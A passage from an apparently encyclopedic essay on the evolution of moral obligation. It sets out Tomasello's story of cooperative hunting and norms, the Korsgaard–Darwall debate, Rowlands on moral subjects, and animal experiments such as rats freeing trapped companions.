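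The next step is partner choice, which means picking good partners and avoiding bad ones. Nobody wants to hunt with someone who is clumsy or grabs all the meat, and a person nobody picks will starve. Since people judge each other as partners, the spearer has reason to care what the chaser thinks of him. Tomasello holds that in time the spearer comes to care about being a good partner as part of who he is, and calls this a person's cooperative identity.

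Hunting together also produces standards. After several hunts, both partners know what the chaser and the spearer each have to do if they are to eat. These standards, which Tomasello calls role ideals, begin as practical knowledge about hunting antelope. They apply to whoever takes the role, so if the two swap places tomorrow, she will have to keep still, just as he should have today.

Tomasello derives from this the idea of self-other equivalence, the recognition that partners could swap roles and are subject to the same standards. He takes the idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Since the hunt also needs both partners, the chaser cannot find anything about herself that would entitle her to more of the meat. She may want more, or even take it, but she cannot honestly think that she deserves it. Both partners will think that someone who did nothing towards the hunt deserves none of the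 meat. Tomasello believes that this contrast with free riders is part of what it means to deserve something.

It takes a joint commitment to give the partners a claim on each other, because two people could be equivalent and still owe each other nothing. The hunt is risky for both, since each could have spent the day on smaller but safer food. So before setting out, they assure each other, perhaps only with gestures, that each will play the proper role and share the meat. Tomasello adds that they also tacitly agree that whoever lets the other down will deserve criticism.

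Suppose the spearer wanders off to look for honey and the antelope escapes. The chaser could find someone else to hunt with, which is partner choice, or she could hit him. Hitting him is a form of partner control, which means trying to improve the partner you have. Other animals, such as meerkats, also punish those who do not cooperate, but Tomasello thinks humans added a form of partner control that no other animal has. The chaser protests, which gives the spearer a chance to improve of his own accord, and she can still leave if he doesn't. In Tomasello's view, David Hume, who explained virtue by the approval of onlookers, describes partner choice, which one person can do alone, while Darwall describes partner control, which takes two people.

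The spearer has reason to listen because he knows the standard she appeals to, accepted it before they left, and would say the same in her place. So he agrees with her judgment of him. After a few such occasions he no longer needs to hear the complaint. When he sees some honey, he imagines what she would say, thinks she would be right, and stays where he is. If he goes for the honey anyway, he feels guilty. Tomasello describes this as a pressure that "we" put on "me", and writes it "we > me".

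The philosopher John Protevi's *Outline of Michael Tomasello, A Natural History of Human Morality* lists two companion formulas from the 2016 book, "you > me" for sympathy and "you = me" for equivalence. The three formulas help separate what each part of the story contributes. A sympathetic spearer would worry that the chaser will go hungry, and one who grasped equivalence would give her half the meat. Only the pressure of "we" would make him think that he had to be at his post.

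Tomasello calls the result second-personal morality. It held only between partners or potential partners, so the hunters owed nothing to strangers. He has since admitted that he may have exaggerated how moral this first step was. He now gives more weight to either hunter's other potential partners, since both hunters knew whose side those people would take in a quarrel.

### In-group strangers

The second step came about 150,000 years ago, with modern humans. Their populations grew and split into bands that still belonged to one people, and each people competed with others, sometimes violently. A person now had to deal with what Tomasello calls in-group strangers. They were on her side, and she might have to rely on them, but she had never hunted with them and had no shared past with them.

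A person could recognise strangers from her own group by how they behaved. People who spoke and prepared food as she did had probably grown up among her people, and so would share her skills and could be trusted. Conformity marked people as members of the group, and it was also a practical necessity. If everyone fishes with nets in the same way, two people who have never met can fish together at once. Tomasello suggests that social norms arose from this. Because everyone gains when the group runs smoothly, everyone expects others to do things in "our" way and corrects those who don't.

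The way people corrected each other also changed. On the antelope hunt, the chaser complained because the spearer had let her down. Under a norm, an onlooker who has lost nothing may complain, and he speaks for the group. Tomasello thinks this is why people say "one doesn't do that" or "that's not how it's done", as if the rule did not depend on anybody in particular. Some of these rules, such as how to prepare a meal, only mark who belongs to the group. Others concern harm and fairness, which people had cared about since the first step, and these became moral norms. Tomasello roughly matches the two steps with Darwall's two kinds of obligation. The spearer has a directed obligation to the chaser, while a norm places an "obligation period" on everyone.

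The two hunters made their own agreement, but a child is born into norms her people already have. Tomasello has to explain why she should regard these norms as legitimate, rather than as rules that stronger people impose on her. He proposes that she identifies with her people and so sees herself as a kind of co-author of the rules "we" made. If she breaks one, she can keep her place in the group by justifying herself in terms of values that the others share. A woman who neglects her duties to save a drowning child has a good excuse in everyone's eyes, including her own. The same identification supports institutions, as when a people makes someone a chief, with the right to declare war and the duty to consult the elders first.

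Tomasello puts "objective" in quotation marks when he writes about objective right and wrong. He thinks these standards feel as if they bind any rational being because people once saw outsiders as barbarians who hardly counted as rational. He asks whether humans would owe invading Martians an apology for failing to cooperate with them, and suggests we might pity them without feeling we owed them anything. The community to which people feel obligated is therefore much narrower in his account than Darwall's moral community, which includes everyone with second-personal competence. Tomasello can explain why slave owners might have felt no obligation to the people they enslaved. It does not follow that they had no obligation, because his theory concerns the sense of obligation.

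The developmental psychologist Melanie Killen raised a related worry, that cooperation can be immoral, as when people cooperate to rob a bank. Tomasello replied that there is honour among thieves and that the Mafia has a moral code for its own members. Within such groups there is loyalty, blame and guilt, which he wants to explain. The reply is consistent, but it means his account describes how people came to hold one another to standards, not which standards are right.

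In the 2016 book, Tomasello treats a cultural group as a single agent that pursues goals and corrects itself. Birch doubts that early human groups existed in this form. He objects that anthropologists have long distrusted the idea of the "tribe", since many small societies have no sharp boundaries. He thinks that early people probably lived in overlapping networks, each centred on an individual. These networks would still include in-group strangers, such as friends of friends, but they make it less clear who belonged to the "we" whose norms everyone was supposed to have created.

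In Tomasello's view, people kept the older attitudes when they acquired the newer ones. The opening chapter of his 2016 book illustrates this with a burning shelter. A man first saves his child or spouse, without thinking about it. Next he saves the partner who has been fighting the fire with him, because they are in it together. Then he saves everyone else in the group impartially, perhaps starting with the most vulnerable. Ape sympathy, the morality of partners and the morality of norms can lead to different choices, and Tomasello traces many moral dilemmas to conflicts among them.

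### From having to climb the tree to owing

An ape that wants an apple has to climb the tree. Tomasello calls this instrumental pressure, and he thinks the force of obligation grew out of it. The pressure already feels like obligation, since the ape may not enjoy climbing, but it doesn't involve anyone else. In humans, goals came to include keeping a partner as well as getting food, so people also had to treat their partners properly. Other primates can monitor their own actions too, but humans became able to do so from the point of view of "we".

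The spearer could have three reasons for staying at his post. He might stay for the instrumental reason that there will be no antelope otherwise, because the chaser will tell everybody that he is unreliable, or because leaving would fall short of what he and the chaser both expect of a spearer. Suppose he leaves, the antelope happens to fall into a ravine, and nobody ever finds out. The first two reasons would give him nothing to regret, and only the third would make him feel guilty. Tomasello draws the same distinction between caring what "they" will think, which he associates with strategy and shame, and caring what "we" think, which he associates with morality and guilt.

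Tomasello distinguishes why a motive evolved from what the motive is, so he can hold that a guilty conscience isn't self-interested even if it benefits a person only by getting them chosen as a partner. Sex evolved because it produces children, but people mostly have it for other reasons. Similarly, early humans who treated others fairly may have had the most offspring without having offspring in mind.

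This answers the charge of disguised selfishness, but Birch asks a harder question, which is why natural selection would have produced anything as elaborate as judgements about what people owe. Tomasello's book proposes that feelings of obligation made partners trust each other more deeply, which let them take on riskier and more rewarding hunts. But early humans could already trust one another, and selection might have strengthened that trust simply by increasing the bonding hormone oxytocin during cooperation. Birch adds that nearly every evolutionary explanation of moral judgement faces the same difficulty. Tomasello could reply that stronger trust does not help a hunter identify which partner deserves it, or make an unreliable partner improve. Protest does both, but it is unclear whether a protest has to involve a judgement about what is owed.

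Tomasello also argues that neither of two simpler mechanisms, sympathy and tit-for-tat, could have produced obligation. Greater sympathy might explain why children help a partner more than they help others. It would not explain why, as Tomasello reports, they share a joint haul equally and no more than equally, or why they ask permission or apologize when they drop out of a joint game. Nor would it explain why children who agree to roll a die for the rewards are content to get less. Greater sympathy would lead them to give more, but these children seem to care whether everyone is treated fairly.

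Tit-for-tat does not explain why I would think that a favour you did me gave you a claim on me. If you scratch my back, I may feel grateful and scratch yours, but unless I think you have that claim, I will not feel that I owe it to you. Tomasello notes that young children who fail to return a favour typically do not apologise or make excuses, although they do when they break a commitment. He adds that some societies treat every gift as creating a debt, but many do not. He thinks that the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby come closer by supposing that trade involves something like an agreement, but that they still take for granted that agreements bind, which is what he wants to explain.

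He makes the same complaint about theories that rely on reputation. The prospect of a bad reputation gives me a reason to return a favour, or appear to, but no reason to think my critics are right.

### What is history and what is experiment

In his reply to critics, Tomasello calls his account a "speculative history" in the tradition of Hobbes and Rousseau, "consistent with, but by no means determined by" the known facts. He does not rely on fossils. He claims that almost everyone agrees that humans first began to forage together in new ways and later formed large cultural groups, and he says that the exact dates do not matter for his argument. This is a fair defence of the two transitions, but not of his claims about what early humans thought and felt, because we cannot tell from bones or spears whether a hunter felt guilty. The philosopher Philip Pettit also doubts, in *Naturalizing Tomasello's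 history of morality* (2018), that the story explains why early humans would have developed notions such as respect and desert.

The experiments, which tested living children and apes, best support the claims that children of about three treat a partner differently from a bystander and that chimpanzees in similar tests mostly do not. Children also begin to enforce their group's norms at around three and become more attached to the group over the next two years. Tomasello reads the order of these changes as a clue to the order in which they evolved. He is reasoning by analogy, but a toddler has parents who feed her and already have norms, and nobody has ever observed a human population with partners but no culture. He admits that nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Western, educated and fairly rich societies. He says that cultural differences in moral behaviour before the age of three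 would count against his account, and hardly anyone has looked for them.

Tomasello's view of apes is also disputed, and he acknowledges that other researchers credit chimpanzees and orangutans with joint commitments and norms. He replies that if they were right, it would be unclear why apes have not built cultures like those of humans. But apes could lack such cultures for other reasons, such as having no language in which to teach.

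Van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026) offer a rival history in *Social interdependencies*, placing the origin of obligation in parental care, long before there were humans. A bird that has left its nest to find food must return without the sight of its chicks to prompt it, and they regard this urge to care as morality in its minimal form. Young animals have expectations of their parents, and throw tantrums during weaning when the parents disappoint them. Van Schaik and colleagues think the same mechanisms, including oxytocin, later evolved to support bonds between mates and friends. They cite studies in which a monkey or ape is more likely to help its groomer just after a grooming session, and conclude that it feels some obligation to do so.

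Tomasello had already answered a similar proposal in 2020. He argued that maternal care cannot explain why a full sense of obligation arose only in the human lineage, since mothers care for their young in practically all mammals. Van Schaik and colleagues dispute the assumption that it arose only there. Even so, Tomasello listed parent-child relations among the things his theory still has to cover.

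Part of the disagreement is about words, since van Schaik and colleagues count a felt motivation to help as a minimal obligation, whereas Tomasello would call it sympathy or gratitude. The rest concerns what happens when an animal fails to help. Van Schaik and colleagues expect its disappointed partner to shun or punish it. For Tomasello, a monkey that failed to help its groomer owed her that help only if it could see that she was right to object.

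## Other accounts of what only humans have

Darwall and Tomasello both trace what sets humans apart to dealings between individuals. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks it begins with an individual's ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher emphasizes the ability to follow commands and rules. Charles Darwin thought that any sociable animal would acquire a conscience if it became intelligent enough.

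### Stepping back from a desire

Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, holds that animals act as well as respond by reflex. When a person smells a pie, his mouth waters and he goes to the kitchen, but only going to the kitchen is an action, because only that seems to him the fitting thing to do. A cat that chases a mouse also acts in this sense, because it sees the mouse as something to chase. Korsgaard says that the cat acts on instinct, but she uses the word broadly enough to cover learning, as when a puppy that has met a porcupine sees porcupines from then on as things to avoid.

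Korsgaard calls this kind of learning intelligence, and she thinks people often confuse it with rationality. The puppy is aware of the porcupine as something frightening. A rational animal would also be aware that she is afraid and that her fear is inclining her to run, so she could ask whether she should. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) calls the resulting ability normative self-government, the capacity to do something because you think you ought to.

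Kant describes a man who needs money and could borrow it by promising to repay, though he knows he never will. He wants to make the promise but asks himself whether it would be wrong. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, he is asking whether everyone could adopt the principle of making false promises to get money. They could not, because nobody would then believe such promises. So he can give up the plan, however badly he needs the money.

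Korsgaard concludes that other animals have no moral obligations because they are not aware of their principles and so cannot regulate their conduct by assessing them. She allows that one might praise a dog for its sympathy but points out that nobody would blame it for being unprincipled. Unlike Kant, she thinks that humans still owe things to other animals. She counts infants and people with dementia as rational beings whose reason is undeveloped or has stopped working, so she excludes only other animals from that group. She calls the boundary between humans and other animals an empirical question and accepts that another species might turn out to be rational.

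Korsgaard thinks that a rational animal can hold back because it judges that an act would be wrong. Finding an animal that restrains itself would not refute her, because one instinct may have overpowered another. A hungry jackal, for example, may keep away from a carcass because it fears the lions nearby. To count against her view, an ape would have to give up something it wanted when it had nothing to fear or gain, and researchers would need some reason to think that it had assessed the act itself.

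### Do chimpanzees question their beliefs?

Korsgaard draws the same contrast for beliefs. An intelligent animal perceives one thing and so expects another, whereas a rational animal can ask whether it should take the perception as evidence. Psychologists have found this kind of questioning easier to study than the questioning of desires.

Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda and published the results in *Science* in 2025. An experimenter hid food in one of two places, and the chimpanzee chose between them after receiving a clue. It then received a clue that favoured the other place and chose again. One clue was strong, such as a sight of the food, and the other was weak, such as a rattling sound. An animal that just followed the latest clue would switch equally often whichever clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision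 in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that the 15 animals switched significantly more often when the weak clue came first in each of the first two experiments. According to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025), chimpanzees made the rational choice two or three times as often as the other choice across the five published experiments.

A further experiment in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, with 22 animals, makes it less likely that the sight of food simply attracts chimpanzees more than a noise does. In this experiment, the second piece of information only undermined the first clue, without favouring the other location. In one version, a chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or, as a control, a clear screen. In another,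 the animal chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees switched more often after the picture or the stone than after the clear screen or the leaf.

In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Engelmann says this behaviour is very hard to explain "without appealing to some notion of reflection". Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal minds and took no part in the research, agrees that the animals have a complex awareness, but he leaves open what they are aware of, since it is unclear how an animal without language could represent a proposition. A simpler explanation is still possible, in which a chimpanzee keeps a running estimate of how likely the food is to be in a given place and lowers it when a stone accounts for the noise,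 without ever thinking about its own beliefs.

Other experiments suggest that apes at least notice when they might be wrong. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose between two cups, then offered them a smaller but certain reward in exchange. They accepted it more often when they had not seen where the food went. O'Madagain and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, showed apes and children two boxed rewards through windows, then turned the boxes to show them again through lenses that could make a reward look bigger or smaller. When the second view conflicted with their first choice, apes and five-year-olds peeked in from above before choosing again. According to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024), three-year-olds did not.

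If the richer reading is right, chimpanzees already do part of what Korsgaard reserved for rational animals. They do only part of it, because in every one of these experiments the chimpanzee wants the food throughout. The clues bear on where the food is, and even a chimpanzee that swaps a doubtful guess for a certain reward is satisfying its appetite more cleverly. Nothing in the experiments raises the question of whether wanting the food is a good enough reason to take it. Kant's borrower faces a question of that kind, and he could not answer it by learning more about the lender or his own finances.

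In a closer equivalent, the chimpanzee would know where the food was but have some reason not to take it, for example because a partner had done all the work. The experimenters would then have to rule out fear of the partner. Still, Korsgaard cannot dismiss the existing results. She treats questioning beliefs and questioning desires as uses of the same self-consciousness, so if apes can do the first, she needs to explain why they cannot do the second. She admits that her distinctions may not be fine enough to fit every animal.

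Schleihauf suggests that apes lack something social. Humans, she says, "give and ask for reasons". O'Madagain and colleagues found some support for this. When a partner pointed to the box that the participant had not chosen, children of both ages tended to check again, while chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. A newer experiment in the 2026 abstract complicates this result. After seeing a competitor choose the opposite location, 22 chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). In any case, the chimpanzees used the competitor's choice as one more clue about the food, and nobody asked them to justify their own choice.

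### The second person within

In her 2007 commentary on Darwall, Korsgaard considers whether a person must answer to somebody else to have obligations, or whether answering to herself is enough. When Kant's borrower decides that he may not make the false promise, he uses his own authority to forbid it, and he is accountable to himself if he disobeys. Korsgaard infers that every rational agent has a "second-personal voice within", so a person can address a demand to herself.

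She concedes that, by itself, this shows only that I owe it to myself to treat you in a certain way. If the man who promised to help a friend move house and then stayed in bed answered only to himself, he would have let himself down, and his friend would have nothing to forgive. Korsgaard accepts that we need Darwall's second-personal reasons to explain why he owes his friend help.

Darwall needs something like Korsgaard's inner voice. He quotes with approval Kant's remark that I can recognise an obligation to others only by putting myself under obligation at the same time. This seems to support Korsgaard's view that the ability to bind oneself comes first, but Darwall holds that people discover this ability only by responding to one another's demands.

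Darwall's argument relies on a character he calls the naive practical reasoner. She might want her garden to bloom and take her desire as a sign that a blooming garden is worth having, much as she takes what she sees as a sign of what is there. She can weigh her options and act sensibly without supposing that she gives herself laws or is accountable to anyone. He concludes that deliberation alone does not reveal the authority over ourselves that moral obligation requires.

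Korsgaard replies that this reasoner is already giving herself laws. If she thinks she must bring about whatever is valuable, she treats this as a principle that binds any rational agent unconditionally, and Kant's test applies to any such principle. Korsgaard also uses the example against Darwall. A commander and a soldier might both believe that it is simply good for inferiors to obey superiors. They could then give and accept orders as naively as the gardener tends her garden, and it would be unclear why their orders should commit them to anything moral.

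Korsgaard's other objection is that people seem free to opt out of Darwall's second-person standpoint, since someone might never resent anybody or hold anybody responsible. Darwall answers that this would be psychologically very difficult, noting that even Stalin was given to resentment and self-justification, but he concedes that it would not be incoherent. Korsgaard objects that such a person might never learn that they were autonomous. On her own view, the voice within makes the second-person standpoint unavoidable.

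Schaab, in *Kant and the Second Person*, thinks the two sides are closer than this suggests. Darwall accepts that each person has to work out her obligations from her own point of view. He denies only that an argument can succeed if it is "merely first-personal", meaning that it starts from a point of view in which she does not yet see herself as accountable to others.

Korsgaard and Darwall each seem to be right about something the other needs. A being must be able to bind itself to accept a complaint as justified, but if it bound only itself, it would owe nothing to anyone else. They would disagree about a solitary animal. Orang-utans live mostly alone, and if one of them could question its desires, Korsgaard would have to count it as a moral agent even if it had never faced a complaint. Darwall would count it as one only if it could recognise a complaint.

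### Obeying when nobody is watching

Korsgaard has also speculated about how self-government began. In many social species, low-ranking animals let high-ranking ones eat and mate first, often without a fight. She thinks this looks like respect for authority, and she suggests that our ancestors became rational when they began to exert a kind of dominance over themselves.

Mihailov (2015), in *Does the Origin of Normativity Stem from the Internalization of Dominance Hierarchies?*, doubts that dominance resembles authority closely enough. He cites an experiment in which Coe and Rosenblum (1984) confined the top-ranking male of a group of macaques to a transparent box. Although he could not reach them, the low-ranking males kept away from the females. When the researchers took him out of sight, the low-ranking males immediately began to mate. When he returned, they gave him wide, submissive grins,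 which Coe and Rosenblum took as a sign that they knew they had broken a social rule. Mihailov thinks they may only have been trying to soften the punishment.

Korsgaard could reply that dominance became authority only once animals turned it on themselves. But the macaques' restraint ended when the dominant male left, so nearly everything that matters would have to come from the turn inward rather than from dominance. Mihailov thinks human cooperation is a more promising origin, and refers to Tomasello and Kitcher.

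In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Kitcher starts his history with the social life of chimpanzees and bonobos. Kitcher (2012) argues that living in such groups requires psychological altruism, in which an animal changes its own wishes and intentions when it perceives what others want. A chimpanzee might leave some fruit for a companion who is eyeing it. This altruism fails when the temptation is strong enough, and the group then has to repair the damage. Chimpanzees spend up to six hours a day huddled together at tense times, according to the London Review of Books' review of the book.

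According to Kitcher, our ancestors found a better remedy, which he calls normative guidance. They learned to follow rules that made them behave as an altruist would even when their altruism failed. The philosopher Ivo Wallimann-Helmer explains that normative guidance in its most primitive form meant obeying commands that others enforced by punishment. Later, our ancestors discussed the rules and agreed on them.

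Kitcher's first stage requires much less than Korsgaard or Darwall would. A man who leaves his neighbour's meat alone because the band beats thieves has not asked whether he should take it. As Pufendorf saw, fear of punishment is not yet a sense of obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* defines normative guidance more strictly, as being moved by judgements about how people ought to act. Kitcher therefore has to explain how people went from obeying out of fear to making such judgements.

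Kitcher also has to explain how the man differs from macaques, which hold back too while an enforcer is watching. The best answer is that the man can remember a command, apply it to cases nobody mentioned, and follow it when he is alone. On this view, infants lack normative guidance until they can follow instructions, and other apes lack it altogether. Apes that followed a group rule to their own disadvantage, with no enforcer nearby, would be strong evidence against Kitcher's claim.

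Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) also object to Kitcher's history. They argue that early humans needed ethics to solve other, equally fundamental problems of living together, long before the date Kitcher gives for its appearance. If so, failures of altruism do not explain why normative guidance arose, though it could still be unique to the human line.

### Darwin's swallow

Darwin thought that conscience required no special new ability. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he wrote that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed as far, or nearly as far, as the human one. He imagined a swallow that abandons her chicks because the urge to migrate is briefly stronger than her attachment to them. When she arrives in the south the urge is gone, and if her memory were vivid enough that she kept picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger,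 she would suffer agonies of remorse.

Darwin explained human conscience in the same way. A hungry man who takes someone else's food soon stops being hungry, but he still cares about his companions and their good opinion. When he looks back, he is dissatisfied with himself and resolves to act differently. Fieser (2001) recounts in *Evolution and Ethics* that comparing past and future actions is central to this theory. Darwin saw no reason to think that other animals could make such comparisons and approve or disapprove of what they had done, so he too excluded them. But he regarded the whole mental difference between humans and the higher animals as one of degree.

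Korsgaard credits Darwin with trying to explain normative self-government but finds his explanation unsatisfactory. The swallow in his example wishes she had stayed, but it does not follow that she thinks she ought to have. Lasting desires also need not be moral. A man who has hated an enemy for years may spare him in a moment of pity and always regret it, but his regret is not a guilty conscience. Darwin can appeal to the disapproval of others, which language allows them to express, but the man would still need some reason to think their disapproval is justified.

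No other animal has an intellect close to the human one, so nobody can test Darwin's prediction directly. A sociable species that matched humans in memory and reasoning but showed no trace of conscience would refute it. Young children offer an indirect test. In the lens experiment, apes double-checked conflicting evidence and three-year-olds did not. Yet in Tomasello's studies, children of about three object when a partner breaks a commitment, and apes apparently do not. If conscience simply grew with intellect, one would expect the apes to be ahead in both. The comparison is imperfect because the lens task is a narrow measure of intellect and three-year-olds can already talk.

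## The case that some animals act morally

Frans de Waal, a Dutch primatologist, was Darwin's best-known modern ally. He began his career when most people still pictured nature as a bloody struggle. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2025), his early work changed that picture by showing that animals avoid, soften and settle conflicts to keep relationships that benefit them. In *'Any Animal Whatever'*, Flack and de Waal (2000) describe reciprocity and food sharing, reconciliation after fights, consolation, and stepping in to stop or mediate others' quarrels as building blocks of moral systems.

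De Waal also described animals giving help that seemed to suit another animal's goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) recounts a case from Arnhem Zoo, where the chimpanzee Krom tried and failed to get a tyre full of water off a climbing frame. Her nephew Jakie took it down and set it upright in front of her. De Waal thought that Jakie understood what his aunt wanted and cared whether she got it.

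Any one such case is easy to explain without a moral motive. A chimpanzee that hugs the loser of a fight, for example, may be maintaining an alliance. De Waal appealed to simplicity in reply. A chimpanzee that strokes the victim of an attack behaves much like a person who picks up a crying child, and it would be odd to attribute the first act to instinct and the second to decency when the two species are so closely related. This is a reason to start by assuming a shared motive, though evidence of a difference could still overturn that assumption.

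Tomasello can accept nearly all of this, since he too credits apes with sympathy. De Waal himself was "reluctant to call a chimpanzee a 'moral being'" because he saw little evidence that other animals judge actions that do not affect them directly. He thought humans had built on much older emotions by adding an ability to think about good and bad in general, apart from their own situation.

### Acting for a moral reason

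The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that some animals may act morally without that ability. In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, Rowlands (2012) starts with an elephant called Grace. Eleanor, the matriarch of another family, was dying and could no longer stand. Grace helped her up and gently pushed her to make her walk, but Eleanor fell again. Grace cried out, tried once more to lift her, and stayed beside her for an hour as night fell. Rowlands does not claim to know Grace's motive. He argues only that nothing in the concept of morality rules out that she acted from compassion, and that compassion would be a moral motive.

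Rowlands's argument depends on separating moral motivation from responsibility, which philosophers usually conflate. He calls a being a moral subject if moral considerations at least sometimes move it to act, whether or not it is also a moral agent. To show that a being can be motivated to do something without being responsible for it, he imagines that his wife has secretly hypnotised him, so that he longs to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud". He mops because he wants to, but he deserves no credit for it. He thinks animals could similarly have moral motives without deserving praise or blame.

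Rowlands also has to say what makes an emotion moral when the animal has no moral concepts. Suppose Smith is indignant because he thinks Jones snubbed him. If she did not, his indignation rests on a mistake of fact. If she did, but he had behaved so badly that she was entitled to, his indignation is misplaced. It fits the situation only if Jones did wrong. Rowlands therefore calls an emotion moral if it is misplaced unless some moral claim is true, whether or not the one who feels it can think that claim. Grace's compassion would fit only if Eleanor's suffering was bad, even if Grace could never think that it was bad.

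This places the moral subject between the moral agent and the moral patient, and Darwall's theory could accommodate it. Grace would be like the man who takes his foot off yours only because it hurts you. Darwall could agree that she acted for a good reason and still deny that she owed Eleanor anything.

### Why reflection does not supply control

Korsgaard would object that Grace cannot step back from her feelings and ask whether to act on them. According to Rowlands, this objection has a long history, because both Kant and Aristotle require a moral being to reflect on what it does. He reconstructs the reasoning behind it as follows:

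- An animal that cannot examine its motives has no control over them.
- If it has no control over them, there is no sense in saying that it ought to follow or resist them, since "ought" implies "can".
- A moral motive is one that its owner ought to follow or ought to resist.
- Such an animal therefore has no moral motives, only urges that push it about.

To test this, Rowlands imagines a man called Myshkin, after the hero of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin hates to see people suffer, delights in their happiness, and spends his life helping them, but he cannot ask himself whether his feelings are the right ones. Marlow, named after Joseph Conrad's narrator, examines every motive and nearly always judges correctly. Suppose that Marlow, on reflection, always approves of what Myshkin feels and does, because an unconscious process reliably gives Myshkin the right feelings for good reasons that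 he cannot access. Rowlands finds it unreasonable to deny that Myshkin acts morally, and regards him as a different kind of moral subject from Marlow.

Rowlands's main argument is that Marlow has no more control over his feelings than Myshkin has, though the objector will say that he does. Marlow judges his motives, but something makes him judge them one way and not another. Some psychologists think a person's situation shapes such judgments far more than he realises, so Marlow might approve of quite different motives if he worked as a prison guard. Even if they are wrong, having an opinion about a motive gives Marlow no more control over the opinion than having a motive gives Myshkin over the motive. If Marlow also assessed his opinions, he would need control over those assessments too. Rowlands thinks philosophers have expected something like magic to happen when a mind reflects on itself.

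The argument shows that reflection is not enough for control, but it leaves open whether reflection contributes to control or is even necessary for it. A steering wheel alone does not enable anyone to control a car, but drivers still need one. Rowlands claims only that reflection's failure to provide control strongly suggests that reflection is not necessary either.

Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, accepts the argument about reflection but objects to what Rowlands infers from it. She thinks that animals have some control, because they can select among their motives without being aware of doing so. When a dog in a widely shared video dragged an injured dog off a busy road, it presumably felt both fear and concern, and it could have given up sooner. People often choose in the same unreflective way, for instance when deciding exactly how to swing at a ball. Schrynemakers also argues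 that if, as in Rowlands's image, Marlow's judgments push him around just as feelings push Myshkin around, it is hard to see why Marlow should be responsible for what he does. Rowlands answers that responsibility depends on understanding, which Marlow has and Myshkin lacks. But someone who fully understood what he was doing and could do nothing about it would seem unlucky rather than guilty.

Her own solution relies on a disputed theory of free will, which says that an agent can start an action that earlier events did not make inevitable. A reader can share her doubt without accepting that theory. Rowlands makes a good case that a being can have moral motives without reflecting on them, but his case that control has nothing to do with responsibility is weaker.

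### Smaller moral abilities

Several philosophers have since tried to identify the minimum a moral subject needs. One of them, Susana Monsó, argues that it doesn't need to understand minds. In emotional contagion, one animal automatically catches another's feeling, as when one baby's crying sets off another's. Suppose a rat catches the distress of a drowning companion and therefore wants to help. Monsó holds that, because this process reliably responds to distress in others, the rat's feeling is about its companion's distress, and the rat helps because of that distress. The rat doesn't need to think that distress is bad, or even that its companion has a mind.

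Wrage (2022), in *Caring animals and care ethics*, reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of care, which starts from looking after particular people rather than from general rules. She thinks moral care requires both feelings that lead one to meet another's needs and responsibility for what happens to the other in the future, and she finds these in animal parents. She does not require that a parent be able to answer afterwards for having failed, whereas Darwall makes answering for failure central to morality.

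Monsó and Andrews, in *Animal Moral Psychologies*, add capacities for autonomy and for norms to those for care, though they say there is less evidence for these so far. Kristin Andrews, a philosopher who works on animal minds, calls the simplest capacity for norms naïve normativity, which she describes in The Brains Blog's *Naïve normativity* as the capacity to think about "how we do things around here". She thinks it starts with a sense of belonging. The goslings that the biologist Konrad Lorenz hatched took him for their mother, were calm near him and became upset when he left. Andrews suspects that children's sense of what to do likewise grows from knowing which people they belong with. In some chimpanzee communities all the adults crack nuts with stones, and a young chimpanzee there might see this as how "we" do it. But it might simply be copying its mother, and Tomasello would want to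 see it object when others did it wrong.

In *Wild Justice*, the biologist Marc Bekoff and the ethicist Jessica Pierce say they think that dogs follow rules of fair play. A large dog holds back when it plays with a small one, and other dogs tend to exclude a dog that is too rough. In *Can Animals Be Moral?*, a review of Rowlands's book, Pierce agrees with him that acting morally does not require reflection or impartial principles. Play is useful evidence because a dog that wanted only to win would have no reason to hold back. But a dog might also hold back to keep the game going, since a small dog that gets hurt stops playing. The dogs' restraint shows that they adjust to their partners, but it is harder to tell whether they also think a rough player has done something wrong.

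### Rats that free a companion

Rats are one of the best test cases, because researchers have varied the experiments many times and Monsó and Andrews have traced the dispute in detail. In 1959 Russell Church found that rats stopped pressing a lever for food when doing so gave a neighboring rat a shock. Marc Hauser, who wrote a book on the evolution of morality, suggested that the rats found it unpleasant to be near another rat in pain, or feared revenge.

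In 2011 Inbal Bartal and colleagues trapped a rat in a small container that its cagemate could open from outside. Free rats learned to open it. When the container was empty or held a toy rat, they generally left it shut or took much longer to open it. When a second container held chocolate chips, they tended to open both and share the chocolate. To test the simpler explanation that the free rats wanted company, Bartal and colleagues had the trapped rat come out into a separate compartment, where the two could not meet. The free rats kept opening the door.

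Alan Silberberg and colleagues suspected that the order of these tests mattered, so they ran the same rats through three conditions in a row. In the first, the trapped rat was released into a separate compartment, and the free rats took longer to release it over successive trials. In the second, it came out beside the free rat, and the free rats became quicker. They stayed quick in the third, when the trapped rat was again released into the separate compartment. In this last condition the released rat often went back into the tube, so opening the door may have kept the pair close. Silberberg and colleagues concluded that the rats wanted contact, since concern for the trapped rat should have led them to behave much the same way in all three conditions.

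This experiment is flawed because a sensor opened the container whenever the free rat came near, so nobody knows how often the rat meant to open it. In the 2011 version, the rat had to work to open the door. The order effect still raises a concern about Bartal's control condition, because a rat that has once gained company by opening a door may keep opening it out of habit.

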